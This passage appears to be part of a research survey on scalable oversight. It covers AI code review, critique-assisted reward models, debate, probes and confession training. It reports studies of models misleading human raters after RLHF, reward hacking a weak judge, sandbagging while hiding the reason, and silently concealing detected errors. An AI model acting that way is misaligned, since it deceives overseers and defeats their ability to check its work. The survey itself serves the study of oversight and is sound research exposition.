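Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. If the bug would take only 15 minutes to fix, the chance must be above about 86%. The reviewer should therefore mention a security hole even when it is uncertain, but leave out most remarks about style.

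The same formula supports a different balance in training, where no developer has to read the comments. Trębacz and colleagues write that automatic checks used to train a coding model should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. They therefore treat reviewing code for developers as a separate task.

Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

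### What deployment data cannot show

A change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors often make the change with Codex's help, and may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. They can also ignore a correct comment. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) described dismissing comments several times and discovering, after an hour of close study, that Codex had been right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

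The lower figure for code written by Codex is similarly hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be less accurate on that code or people may care less about fixing it.

Acceptance rates also leave out every bug that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues tested a new reviewer's recall on problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found many of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. This test can't count bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed.

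Over-reliance would make missed bugs more harmful. Trębacz said that some people were already relying on the reviewer to verify their code, and could take its approval to mean that the code was safe to deploy. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This is encouraging, but better code from newer models could also explain the drop, and the count leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

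Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured missed bugs more directly. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI agents review 1,000 of these pull requests. An agent succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

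The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. The best result from a model released five months earlier was 47.7%. The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code and 64.2% of those they had caught afterwards, which were the ones where developers most needed help.

Agents did considerably worse on 800 further pull requests from a large company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some also relied on misleading descriptions that the programmers had written. The agents worked alone in these tests, so the results don't show how many of the missed bugs a person would have caught after reading the agent's review.

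## How assisted judgements become a reward

An assisted rating affects a policy only once it becomes a reward, usually through a reward model. Researchers have used critiques in this step in several ways, which differ in what earns a reward and what people still decide.

| Design | What earns a high reward | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to assisted ratings (two-step recursive reward modelling) | An answer that people rate highly after reading critiques of it | How good the answer is, and whether the critiques are helpful |
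| Reward taken from the critique (two-step debate) | An answer whose best critique people reject | Whether the critique is helpful |
| Reward model that writes a critique before it scores | An answer that the model scores highly after criticising it | Which of two answers they prefer, usually without seeing a critique |
| Model that judges by written principles | An answer that the model prefers under a principle | What the principles are |

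In two-step recursive reward modelling (RRM), the reward model learns to predict the rating a person would give an answer with critiques in view. Its own input can be just the prompt and the answer, as usual. If it learns this well, the policy loses reward for flaws that only an assisted rater would notice. But the reward model then has to detect those flaws without the critiques.

### What a higher detection rate changes

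A simple example, with made-up scores, shows how critiques could change what a policy learns. Suppose the policy can give a sound answer or one with a hidden flaw that makes it look better. The flawed answer scores 1 point more than the sound one if the rater misses the flaw, and 2 points less if the rater finds it. If raters find the flaw at a rate d, the flawed answer's expected advantage is

(1 − d) − 2d = 1 − 3d

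Training favours the flawed answer whenever d is below one third. The labellers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment found 27% of planted flaws without critiques and 45% with them. At 27% the flawed answer has an advantage of 0.19, and at 45% it has a disadvantage of 0.35. Assisted raters still miss more than half of the flaws, but training pushes the policy away from them. If the reward model learns these averages exactly and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by about 6.7 without critiques and divides them by about 33 with critiques.

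Critiques can also lead raters to mark down sound answers for faults that don't exist. If raters wrongly take 2 points off a fraction f of sound answers, the flawed answer's advantage becomes −0.35 + 2f. The flawed answer again scores higher on average once f exceeds 0.175, or a little more than one sound answer in six.

Saunders and colleagues didn't measure f, because they checked the labellers' critiques only on misleading summaries. They acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. The rate f probably depends on how the help is presented to raters, since Jain and colleagues found that showing people an assistant's verdict and reasoning misled them when the assistant was wrong.

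An average detection rate can also hide a problem, because training changes which flaws the policy produces. Suppose two kinds of flaw are equally common at first, and assisted raters find 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second. The average is 45%, but the second kind has an advantage of 0.4. Training removes the first kind and makes the second more common, so the detection rate falls towards 20% unless the critic learns to find the second kind.

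### Rating the answer or the critique

In two-step debate, people judge only the critique. This helps if an answer is too long or technical for them to judge as a whole, because they only have to check one complaint. But every valid complaint counts equally.

One of Saunders and colleagues' sample summaries, about the US politician Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, misspells "principles" as "principals". The model wrote five critiques, all about this word, and a labeller marked three as helpful. Under the debate rule, the spelling mistake counts as much against the summary as misreporting the article would.

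Saunders and colleagues tested the debate rule on pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. Their largest model tried to pick the honest one in two ways. The first method used its critiqueability score, which directly estimates whether a summary has a flaw. The second used the highest helpfulness score among several critiques the model wrote of each summary, because a bad summary should attract a better critique. The second method became more accurate as the number of critiques grew, but it never matched the first and seemed to be levelling off below it. For this task, a simple form of two-step debate would probably work less well than ordinary RLHF.

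The test used the helpfulness score in place of human judges. The score is a poor substitute because it estimates whether a critique is valid, not how serious the fault is. The task also favoured direct ratings. People could judge these summaries fairly well, so most of their mistakes were probably careless, and careless mistakes average out over many ratings. If an answer misleads nearly everyone in the same way, more ratings don't help, and judging a critique may be more reliable. Even so, Saunders and colleagues thought debate might be harder to get started because it needs a dependable helpfulness model, whereas in RRM a person can read several critiques and ignore the bad ones.

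### Checking a reward without training on it

Saunders and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to check whether a reward was any good, which takes less compute than training a policy on it. They asked people to compare the answer that the reward ranked highest of N samples with an ordinary one. If people prefer the top-ranked answers no more often than chance, a policy would improve little from training on the reward. If those answers get worse as N grows, the reward is already open to over-optimisation.

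The researchers tested critiques as a reward by having the model criticise each answer and people judge whether the critique was valid and how severe the fault was. They then kept the answer with the least damaging critique. These answers beat ordinary ones. Choosing from four answers was consistently better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four, though the results were noisy. The gains didn't grow with model size. Showing people eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing them one.

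Best-of-N optimises for the reward much less strongly than training does. Picking the best of eight answers makes any particular answer at most eight times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in the earlier example of a confident but wrong answer it multiplied the odds by 58. A reward can therefore pass the best-of-N check and still fail in training. If it already starts to fail at eight samples, that is an early warning.

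### Reward models that write a critique first

A standard reward model reads an answer once and returns a number, so it has no room to work through a difficult answer in words. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the model write a critique c of answer y to prompt x, then compute the reward r(x, y, c) from all three. They trained it to minimise

preference loss + λ · critique loss

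The preference loss is the usual one for pairs of answers, and the critique loss keeps the model able to write critiques. The weight λ balances the two.

The reward model first learned to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It then wrote its own critiques of the training answers and learned to score the answers using those critiques. Training on its own critiques mattered because the reward model has no others when it is used. Without this step, it was clearly worse at choosing answers.

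On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a small model and 5.84 for a larger one. The gains looked smaller when the reward models picked the best of 16 answers from a policy, where critiques raised the share of picks that beat a reference model's answers by 1.84 and 0.89 points respectively. Llama 3.1 405B judged this second test and had also supplied the preferences and the original critiques, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the answers.

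*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, a method that uses no larger teacher model. A model writes ten critiques of each answer and, with each one, scores the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the average scores agree with the recorded preference, which for much of the data came from people. The model then ranks the remaining critiques or merges them into summaries, and trains on the results. It learns mainly to write critiques at first and to predict rewards later.

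The ranking version scored 90.5% on RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for a standard reward model and 87.6% for Critique-out-Loud, all trained on the same preferences. It beat the standard reward model even when trained on a tenth of the data. Yu and colleagues also found that it picked better answers from 16 samples, but they didn't train a policy with it.

Critic-RM's filter works against the purpose of assisted judgement. Suppose people preferred a program because they missed its security hole, and the model's critiques correctly describe the hole and give the program a low score. The scores disagree with the human preference, so the filter throws the pair away. The method can help a reward model predict what unaided people prefer, but it discards the cases where a critique might have changed their minds.

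A reward model that learns only from preferences can also guess the preferred answer after writing a poor critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an extra reward for critiques that resemble human ones. Human critiques are expensive, so a second model is trained on a limited number of them to estimate this reward for other answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a related method in which the reward model's critiques kept improving as the number of pairs with human critiques rose from 0 to 12,000 out of 60,000.

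*EnGRICH* also reports scores for policies trained with earlier reward models. On a creative-writing test, a policy scored 15.24 before training, 19.19 after training with a reward model that had learned only from preferences, and 19.74 with one that had also learned from human critiques. On instructions that a program can check, the same policy scored 84.84 before training and slightly less after training with either reward model. Better critiques seem to have made little difference to the policy here.

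Writing the critique before the verdict can even do harm. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judge models that give a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone. Policies generally did best when the judge gave its verdict first and its critique second, particularly with weaker judges. This may be because a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then bases its verdict on it.

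### Judging by written principles

Some reward models also write the standards they apply. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-GRM, which produces principles for its own scoring. By contrast, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write the principles and a model applies them.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and started with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify what is harmful about its answer. It generates a criticism that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, then a revised answer that advises against doing so. The model criticised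 and revised its answer to each prompt four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers.

At this stage the critiques help to produce better examples but don't affect a reward, and nobody checks whether they are true. Bai and colleagues found that many were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, revising without a critique worked about as well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might show how the model had reasoned.

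In the second stage, the newly trained model gives two answers to a prompt, and another model chooses the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of these choices with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, fitted a reward model to both, and used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. People still decided which answers were helpful, but for harmlessness they only wrote the principles. A model may be too lenient when it judges answers like its own, and people are less likely to notice this without human ratings of harmlessness.

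Human testers found the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the earlier labels had often rewarded evasive answers, while the testers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones.

Some versions of the policy were also trained too hard on this reward and became too harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was nearly always certain of its choice, so the researchers limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the reward model's formula, a probability of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41 between two answers, while 99% corresponds to 4.6. The limit improved results because it stopped confident judgements from pushing the policy to extremes.

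### Do policies learn to mislead raters?

The case for assisted ratings is strongest if training on unaided ratings teaches models to hide their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could also run.

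| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The story model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still passed the simple tests that raters tended to try. With the general reward model, the rate at which people caught wrong answers fell from 53% to 30%. Under the scores in the worked example, that drop would turn a wrong answer from a loss into a gain.

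Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories short during training. In about 86–88% of examples, the policy received too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of it, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they gave a newer model and its reward model the full stories and fixed some smaller problems, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as reward increased.

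Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, and they didn't repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. Their result suggests that the effect depends heavily on whether the evaluator giving the reward can see the relevant evidence. A critique that quotes the decisive passage would supply some of that evidence.

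*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a pattern similar to the one Wen and colleagues described. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the model made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to give a false impression. RLHF can therefore give a model an incentive to mislead, but how strong that incentive usually is remains uncertain.

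### Training a policy against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to testing the full loop. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model, which didn't change during training. They used the correct answers only to measure real accuracy.

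In the basic version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the policy also acted as the critic, and the judge read its critique before deciding. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This setup, which Kenton and colleagues call debate, resembles two-step RRM, where a person also rates an answer with a critique in view. It differs in that the critic earned its reward by persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was.

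Without a critic, the policy soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic. A policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap to that result. The sustained accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

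In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In the worked example, this corresponds to f approaching 1, where even sound answers lose. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. In similar experiments that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false complaints.

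A critic may also need to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weak judge label answers, without training the debaters. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

No published study appears to have trained a policy on human judgements made with access to critiques and then measured whether the policy's answers were actually better. Saunders and colleagues named this as a possible next step in 2022. They describe OpenAI's earlier work on summarising books as a variant of recursive reward modelling, but its raters had help from summaries, not critiques. More recent experiments have had no human judge. Kenton and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and Jin and colleagues kept a critique for training only if it passed a relevance check and led to a correct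 answer.

The missing experiment would compare two policies trained the same way, except that the raters for one saw critiques. It could use Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems, with people in place of the weaker model and the correct answers again kept out of training.

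## Flaws a model can detect but does not report

A model acting as critic can help a rater only with the flaws it mentions, and it may not mention every flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing how well a model recognises poor answers with how well it explains what is wrong with them.

### Three abilities on one scale

The researchers compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), telling a good answer from a poor one (D, for discrimination), and stating a flaw so that a person can confirm it (C, for critique). These abilities produce a summary, a score and a sentence respectively. To compare them on a common scale, the researchers used best-of-N sampling and measured each ability by the quality of the answer it leads to.

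For G, the model writes one answer. For D, it writes N answers and keeps the one with the lowest critiqueability score. For C, it keeps the one whose critique a person judges least damaging. The gaps are then differences in quality:

GD gap = D − G
GC gap = C − G
CD gap = D − C

A positive GD gap means that the model can detect when its own answers are poor, and a positive GC gap means that its critiques help people pick better answers. A positive CD gap suggests that the model detects some flaws that it does not explain to people.

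One measure of quality is the win rate, which is how often people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model. G scores 50% by definition. D and C can score at most

1 − 1/(2N)

The ceiling comes from comparing the best of N answers with one drawn at random from the same N. With probability 1/N they are the same answer, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the best one wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore 75% for N = 2, which the researchers used for their main results, and about 94% for N = 8.

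This method compares answers to the same question. A scorer tested across many questions could do well by recognising the hard ones, where most answers are wrong, without finding a flaw in any particular answer.

### Gaps in both directions

The GD and GC gaps were positive except when a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and logical formulas (3-SAT), but negative for six-digit addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the CD gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. It showed no consistent trend on the artificial tasks.

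Saunders and colleagues suspect that a negative gap, which seems to mean that a model can explain flaws it can't detect, comes from the way they measured C. Their method gives the critic a reliable judge. Suppose a model has to choose between a correct sum and a wrong one, and its critique of the wrong sum names the wrong digit 70% of the time. The checking program rejects any critique of the correct sum. The critiques therefore identify the correct sum in 70% of cases, and guessing identifies it in half of the rest, so C is 85%. If the same model's discriminator is right 80% of the time, the CD gap is −5 points, even though the model may not know which of its critiques are sound.

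The researchers proposed replacing the judge with the model's own helpfulness score, so that the model would also have to recognise a good critique. They expected this to remove the negative gaps but didn't test it on the artificial tasks. In actual use, a person checks the critiques, so the advantage is real whenever they can do so reliably.

A positive gap can be misleading too. A discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws, without having found one that a critique could describe. The summary results also depend on human ratings, and people miss flaws.

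### What an unreported flaw does to training

If neither the critic nor the rater reports a flaw, the answer keeps its full reward and training doesn't discourage the mistake. Saunders and colleagues therefore argue that, at a minimum, C (the model's critique ability) should be at least as good as G (its ability to generate answers). Otherwise the model can write some good answers but can't explain what is wrong with the worse ones, so training can't favour the good ones.

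Even if D is better than C, training the policy on the discriminator's scores has a drawback, because the discriminator learned from human labels and can repeat the labellers' mistakes. Suppose a lot of code contains a common security hole that nobody has discovered. People will have labelled that code as sound, so a discriminator trained on their labels will approve it. A critic could still describe the hole, and a programmer could confirm it after reading the description. On hard tasks, critiques might therefore reveal flaws that a discriminator has learned to ignore.

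OpenAI's summary of the work describes the unreported flaws as ones that models "can't or don't articulate". A better incentive may be enough to make a model report flaws it can articulate, but the flaws it can't articulate need a different remedy.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a harder version of the problem. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan and choosing a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One plan lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that picture correctly, but the people watching see a safe diamond.

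An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One, the direct translator, reports what the model has worked out, while the other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest report matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits those answers better.

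A critic trained on human ratings could likewise learn to report the flaws that raters would recognise instead of the flaws it has detected, and the difference wouldn't show in the ratings.

Christiano and colleagues argue that recursive reward modelling wouldn't solve this even if every assistant were honest. Training a network to make predictions may be a much more efficient way to gain knowledge than having people and their assistants work out explanations. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that works in the worst case and adds little computation, so they reject a proposal if they find a plausible counterexample.

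In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike illustrates the problem by imagining a system that predicts biological processes in detail but struggles to explain them. The system designs a drug, and neither it nor an equally capable assistant can explain how the drug works. People would have to run trials to find out whether the drug is safe, and trials could miss a side effect that takes many years to appear. Judging the drug with help is no easier than designing it, so recursive reward modelling wouldn't work well.

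### Was the gap too small to matter?

Leike's main reply was that the problem should already be visible if it were serious. The gap between discrimination and critique in the 2022 experiments was "surprisingly small". OpenAI's researchers had since struggled to produce a clear example of the problem on toy tasks, or on a set of programs they had made for the purpose. Leike also argued that a model could not easily hide knowledge from a discriminator, because training can pick up any simple pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. But the gap didn't shrink in larger models, which Leike found worrying.

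This is reasonable evidence that unreported flaws were not a major obstacle to supervising the models of 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about the drug example. The discriminator for summaries learned from flaws that labellers had noticed, so a small gap shows that the critic could explain most kinds of flaw that people already recognise. A flaw that no labeller can recognise may be missing from both D and C, and the gap between them would then be zero. Artificial tasks avoid this problem because a program can determine the right answer, but their flaws, such as a wrong digit, are easy to put into words. The reply therefore leaves open what happens when a model relies on knowledge that people don't have.

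Leike also hoped that researchers might be able to read a model's beliefs directly from its activations. Many have since tried.

### Reading errors from inside the model

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

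*Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well a model's activations and its output probabilities rank correct answers to factual questions above incorrect ones. The activations did better, by an average relative margin of 40%. For some questions, they ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of difference in written solutions to mathematics problems. On a small model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence. The model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. After only the first step of a solution, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that counted words in that step scored 0.59.

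These figures compare solutions to different problems, so the probe may partly be recognising hard problems. To check, the researchers generated several solutions to each problem and compared right and wrong ones. Wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores in three of the four ordinary models tested, but not in a reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions from that model, so the test was weak. They also used the probe to pick one of 12 solutions, which is close to how Saunders and colleagues measured D:

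| How the solution was chosen | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% correct | 72% correct |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can be used to diagnose errors but not to fix them. However, choosing a solution doesn't require changing the model's reasoning, so a probe that reliably recognised errors should have done much better at this task. The result suggests that much of the 0.95 reflects the difficulty of the problem.

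*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also accounted for question difficulty. After this adjustment, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about errors, though less than the headline scores for probes suggest.

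Even when a probe finds real information, the model may have been about to express it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The smallest model answered "yes" every time, which looks like total ignorance, but the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" still contained most of what a probe could find:

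| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when limited to "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC from the two probabilities | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC from a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model gave "yes" a higher probability when the conclusion was valid, but it always rated "yes" as more likely than "no". Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. When the model could reason at length before answering, it reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe. In a separate test, models wrote their own conclusions. Simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

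Saunders and colleagues calculated critiqueability from the same kind of yes-or-no probabilities. Probes of these models would therefore add little to D, at least on synthetic logic problems. The experiment doesn't measure C, because a model that correctly answers "no" hasn't explained why the conclusion fails. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct.

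### Reasoning models that repair errors silently

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, which gives them room to mention a mistake. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a probe found more information about correctness in a reasoning model than in a similar model without reasoning training, but this doesn't mean the reasoning model will mention its mistakes.

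Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning and let the models continue. In one case, the model's reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake. On simple word problems, distilled DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55–78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43% of the errors on the same problems and 82% on harder ones.

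The silent repairs also occurred on new, unpublished problems, and when the researchers hid the question so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. This makes it less likely that the models had remembered the answers or solved the problems again, though a model could still redo part of the calculation without detecting an error.

The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between answers that followed a planted error and answers that followed sound reasoning. Adding this difference to a model's activations improved its detection of errors in other solutions by about five percentage points on one benchmark, and subtracting it made detection worse. The activations therefore seem to affect whether the model reports an error, which suggests that the model can detect some of the errors it does not report. Adding the difference also made Qwen3-4B reject correct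 solutions slightly more often.

Planted errors may exaggerate how common silent repair is. When the models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was correct in at most about 11% of cases. A model may easily notice a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 but miss the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

### Paying a model to admit faults

Training a model to maximise its reward discourages it from reporting a flaw if doing so lowers its answer's score. OpenAI's confession training removes this penalty. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done and states whether its own answer did it. Another model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not change the answer's reward.

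*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training could favour honesty even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a proper solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. In its confession, the model might also fool the judge 50% of the time by denying the trick. But it can instead show exactly how the trick works, and if the judge accepts that admission more than 50% of the time, training favours the admission. This argument relies on the same assumption as critique, that a flaw is easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

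One experiment tested the idea with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers but better at assessing the confessions, where its accuracy eventually approached 100%.

In a later training run, the researchers used several tests of bad behaviour, different from the training tasks, to compare the model's confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour and to count it as a failure. But confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

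Confession training can therefore make a model report more of its faults, but Barak and colleagues didn't measure whether it narrows the CD gap. They measured admissions without comparing them with what a discriminator or probe could detect, so some of the improvement could come from better detection of faults. Confessions also failed more often when the model was confused than when it had broken a rule on purpose. The training seems to work best on faults that the model can already describe, unlike the one in the drug example.

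The fixed format also limits what a model reports. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the questions people ask but leave out information they didn't think to ask for. The system that designs the drug could truthfully confirm that it had met every stated requirement without mentioning a slow-developing side effect that nobody had listed.

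## What goes wrong when a model judges its own work

When a model critiques its own answer, it relies on the same knowledge it used to write it, including anything it has learned incorrectly. If it has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it may give that date in an answer and then fail to flag it as a mistake.

### Corrections that made answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of self-critique. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and used the review to answer again. After two rounds, every model they tested was less accurate than before. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions.

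Earlier studies had reported gains from similar prompts, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so only wrong answers could change. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with this help. When the model had to choose which answers to change, GPT-3.5 made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right on the mathematics problems. An accurate model also has few wrong answers to correct. At 95.5% accuracy, a review that corrects half of the wrong answers still lowers accuracy if it changes more than 2.4% of the right ones to wrong.

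Having copies of one model criticise each other was less accurate than taking a majority vote among the same number of separate responses. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

These models were not trained as critics. Critics trained with reinforcement learning, such as CTRL, cause far fewer right answers to be changed to wrong ones, so the result is mainly a reason not to rely on prompting alone.

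### The same mistake in someone else's message

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own answer begins with that statement, and the model continues from there. Tsui defined the blind spot as

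1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's answer / accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message)

The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. With a blind spot of this size, a model that recovers from 80% of mistakes in a user's message recovers from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own answer.

Tsui traces the difference between ordinary and reasoning models to their training data. The example answers used to train ordinary models almost never show a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while those used for reasoning models often do. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89%.

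Those figures come from planted mistakes. When Tsui moved the models' own mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Many of the mistakes they missed probably came from a lack of knowledge, which changing the prompt can't supply.

The position of an answer in the conversation also affects how a model rates it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code and rate whether it was correct, then compared the ratings with test results. When the model saw its code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the researchers asked for the rating in a follow-up message, and to 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same reply. Ratings rose mainly for faulty code. Telling the model who had written the code made little difference,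 and giving it more room to reason didn't reliably help.

Starting a new conversation is a simple remedy, although the model has to process the code again. It only helps when the model can already recognise the faults, and the score of 0.99 suggests that the faults in this test were easy to recognise. Developers may also fail to notice the bias if they test a model only on code that other models wrote. When a model rated another model's code in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

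A model with aims of its own could also deliberately withhold flaws when judging itself.

### How independent is another model?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own answers with models that checked answers from the same family or from another one. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. They imagined a writer that keeps trying until the checker approves an answer. Its accuracy then approaches the checker's precision, the share of approved answers that are right, so

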